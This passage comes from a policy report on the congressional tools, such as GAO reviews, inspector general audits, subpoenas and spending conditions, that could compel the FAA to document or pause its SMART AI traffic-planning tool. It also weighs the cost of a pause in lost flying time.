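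Even if the GAO accepted on 27 October, had a team free that day, and needed no time between designing the audit and writing it up, the report would not appear until around 17 February 2027. The design would be finished on 27 January, and the shortest comment period would end on 3 February. A real audit will take much longer, and the report could well appear in late 2027. By then, the FAA could have been using SMART nationwide for a year.

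Requesters can ask for a briefing on preliminary findings at any point, so the Democrats don't have to wait for the final report. An early briefing could establish, for example, whether a signed safety assessment exists.

#### What the GAO can obtain

The GAO can get far more information than the lawmakers can. By law, agencies must give it the records it needs, including drafts, internal deliberations and companies' proprietary data, and it can sue if they refuse, according to the GAO (2019). It can sometimes also get information from private contractors. So the FAA couldn't withhold test results on the grounds that they belong to Air Space Intelligence, the tool's developer.

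The public would see less, because the GAO publishes its findings but does not release other agencies' records. A report might confirm that the FAA tested SMART in severe weather but leave out the test data. Members of Congress can ask to see the auditors' working papers after the report comes out.

The GAO can only recommend changes. An agency that receives recommendations has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done or plans to do about each one, and it can disagree. One week before SMART's launch, GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) found that the FAA had no reliable cost estimate for its whole modernization program and was running the first phase from 11,389 separate project schedules. The GAO recommended a full cost estimate and a single master schedule. The Transportation Department partly agreed with both recommendations, and the program continued.

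### The stronger tools

| Tool | Who controls it | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing |
| GAO review | The GAO, usually at Congress's request | Access to records |
| Inspector general's audit | The department's inspector general | Access to records |
| Hearing | The committee or subcommittee chair | Nothing without a subpoena, but officials usually attend |
| Subpoena | The chair or a committee majority, depending on the rules | Documents and testimony |
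| Spending condition | Both houses and the president | A pause |
| Other legislation | Both houses and the president | A pause |

#### The inspector general

The Transportation Department's inspector general audits the department from within, and any member of Congress can ask for an audit. Senate leaders requested audits concerning the same airspace in June 2025, after an Army helicopter's flight to the Pentagon led controllers to order two airliners to break off their landings. They asked the inspectors general of both the Army and the Transportation Department, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Committee Leaders Call for Audits on DCA Airspace Safety Issues*.

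An inspector general knows the FAA well and can be blunt about it but, like the GAO, can only recommend a pause, not order one. Requesting both audits might also lead the GAO to decline, because it considers whether an inspector general is already examining the subject when deciding which requests to accept.

#### Hearings and subpoenas

A chair can call a hearing with little effort and hold it within weeks, but a well-prepared witness can use up a member's few minutes with general assurances. A committee can also subpoena documents, which make evasion harder. Most House committees let the chair issue subpoenas without a vote, though many require the chair to notify or consult the ranking member first.

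A useful subpoena on SMART would be short and could cover the safety assessment, the In-Service Decision if there was one, the department's ruling on whether SMART is high-impact AI, and the comparison of past forecasts with actual traffic. If the records showed that SMART was high-impact and lacked the required safeguards, the committee could demand to know why the FAA was still using it.

The administration could resist a subpoena. Either chamber can hold an official in contempt for defying one, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and lawsuits over documents can last for years. The threat of a subpoena works best when the documents are ordinary and withholding them looks worse than their contents, which is probably true of safety paperwork for a planning tool.

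#### Conditions on spending

Congress could use a spending bill to bar the FAA from using any money to operate SMART until the Transportation Secretary certifies that the agency has completed a safety assessment and sent it to Congress. This condition would be clearer than the one in the October letter because anyone could check whether the FAA had met it.

Democrats have some bargaining power because the FAA wants more money. The GAO reports that the agency needs about $10.2 billion for the second phase of modernization, which includes new software to track aircraft and optimize traffic. The FAA has requested $20 billion for the whole overhaul, and the GAO's figure is probably lower partly because it excludes buildings. The software that predicts congestion is in the part of the project that is still underfunded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains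 ground as safety concerns persist*.

Using that power would be awkward because many Democrats want the money spent. The Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion* reports that Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, the ranking Democrat on a panel that heard the funding request, supported at least $20 billion more and argued against withholding funds. But she was talking about the whole overhaul, and a condition on SMART alone would not affect the rest of the money.

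#### Legislation

Congress regularly passes laws that tell the FAA what to do. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 required an audit of all air traffic control systems from before 2000, according to a senator who helped lead the effort (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Hearing 119-144*). The act also required the agency to tell Congress about important needs that its budget request left out. A requirement to test AI planning tools before using them would be similar.

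Congress has also changed the FAA's plans quickly. In April 2013, after automatic budget cuts, the agency put controllers on unpaid leave and planned to close 149 control towers run by contractors. Delays spread, and within a week Congress passed a bill letting the FAA move up to $253 million between accounts. President Obama signed it, the unpaid leave ended, and the towers stayed open. But both parties wanted that outcome, and the bill helped the agency pay for its work. A bill to pause SMART would restrict a project that the Transportation Secretary has promoted in person, and no Republican appears to have endorsed one.

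### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take control of both houses, they will chair every committee, and Larsen is the obvious candidate to lead House Transportation. If he sends the November questions again as chair, the Justice Department's reason for treating them as optional will no longer apply. If they still go unanswered, he could probably subpoena the answers.

The new majority can also speed up the audit without the president's approval. The GAO treats an instruction in a committee report as a mandate, so such an instruction would move the SMART review from second priority to first and make its findings public as soon as the GAO issues them. The GAO says a chair can also ask it to send a witness to a hearing, where auditors could describe early findings months before they publish a report.

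A binding pause would need Trump's signature, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A spending condition has a better chance than a separate bill because it would be a few lines in a bill that the government needs to stay open. Trump might not veto a whole budget over SMART, but Democrats might not want to risk a shutdown over it, especially since some controllers quit after the last one.

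The most likely way to get a pause is therefore a bargain. The FAA wants billions of dollars and a good relationship with the people who will write its budget, and in return it could offer to suspend SMART at some facilities, or just hand over the documents.

### The case against a pause

Committee Republicans do not appear to have taken a public position on pausing SMART, but their party's leaders on aviation have supported faster modernization in general. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, spoke of a "dire need to fix our troubled airspace" and called the administration's planned upgrades overdue, according to Rev's transcript *Senate Air Traffic Safety Hearing*. An opening statement in Rev's *House Transportation Committee Hearing* urged the FAA to "rewrite the previous playbook" and noted that the GAO had rated air traffic modernization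 as high risk since 1995.

Supporters of moving quickly have a strong example in NextGen, the FAA's previous overhaul, which was launched in 2003. *FAA 'NextGen' US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, NextGen had delivered only about 16% of its expected benefits by the end of 2024. The FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, has said that the agency usually takes 10 to 20 years to do such work and now has to do it in three. It could not meet that deadline if every new tool had to wait until Congress was satisfied.

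The GAO also warns that if modernization slips, the FAA will have to keep relying on failing equipment, with more delays and safety incidents. However, it attributes that risk to missing cost estimates and uncoordinated schedules, not to excessive scrutiny. Pausing SMART would not slow the replacement of old wires and radios, but it might take up the time of people who are also working on FMDS, which the same company is building.

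The direct effect of a pause on flying time depends on how much the FAA uses SMART. The tool saved 30 hours of flying in the first 50 days, or 0.6 hours a day, according to agency figures that Ryan reported. The middle column of this table uses that rate. The last column assumes that SMART saves 10 minutes on 1% of the country's flights. Controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day, according to the GAO, so SMART would save up to 75 hours a day across 450 flights.

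| Length of pause | Flying time lost at the early rate | Flying time lost if SMART helps 1% of flights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8 hours | 1,050 hours |
| 90 days | 54 hours | 6,750 hours |
| 1 year | 219 hours | 27,400 hours |

At the early rate, a 90-day pause would also waste about 26,000 gallons of fuel, which is trivial for a national air system. Even the 6,750 hours in the last column would average six seconds per flight, though passengers on the affected flights would notice. These figures assume the FAA's savings figures are correct and leave out any overloads that SMART prevents, which could matter more than the lost time.

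The length of the pause matters. If the FAA has its safety documents in order, it could hand them over in two weeks and lose very little. A pause until the GAO finishes its review could last a year or more, and by then supporters of modernization could reasonably complain about the delay.
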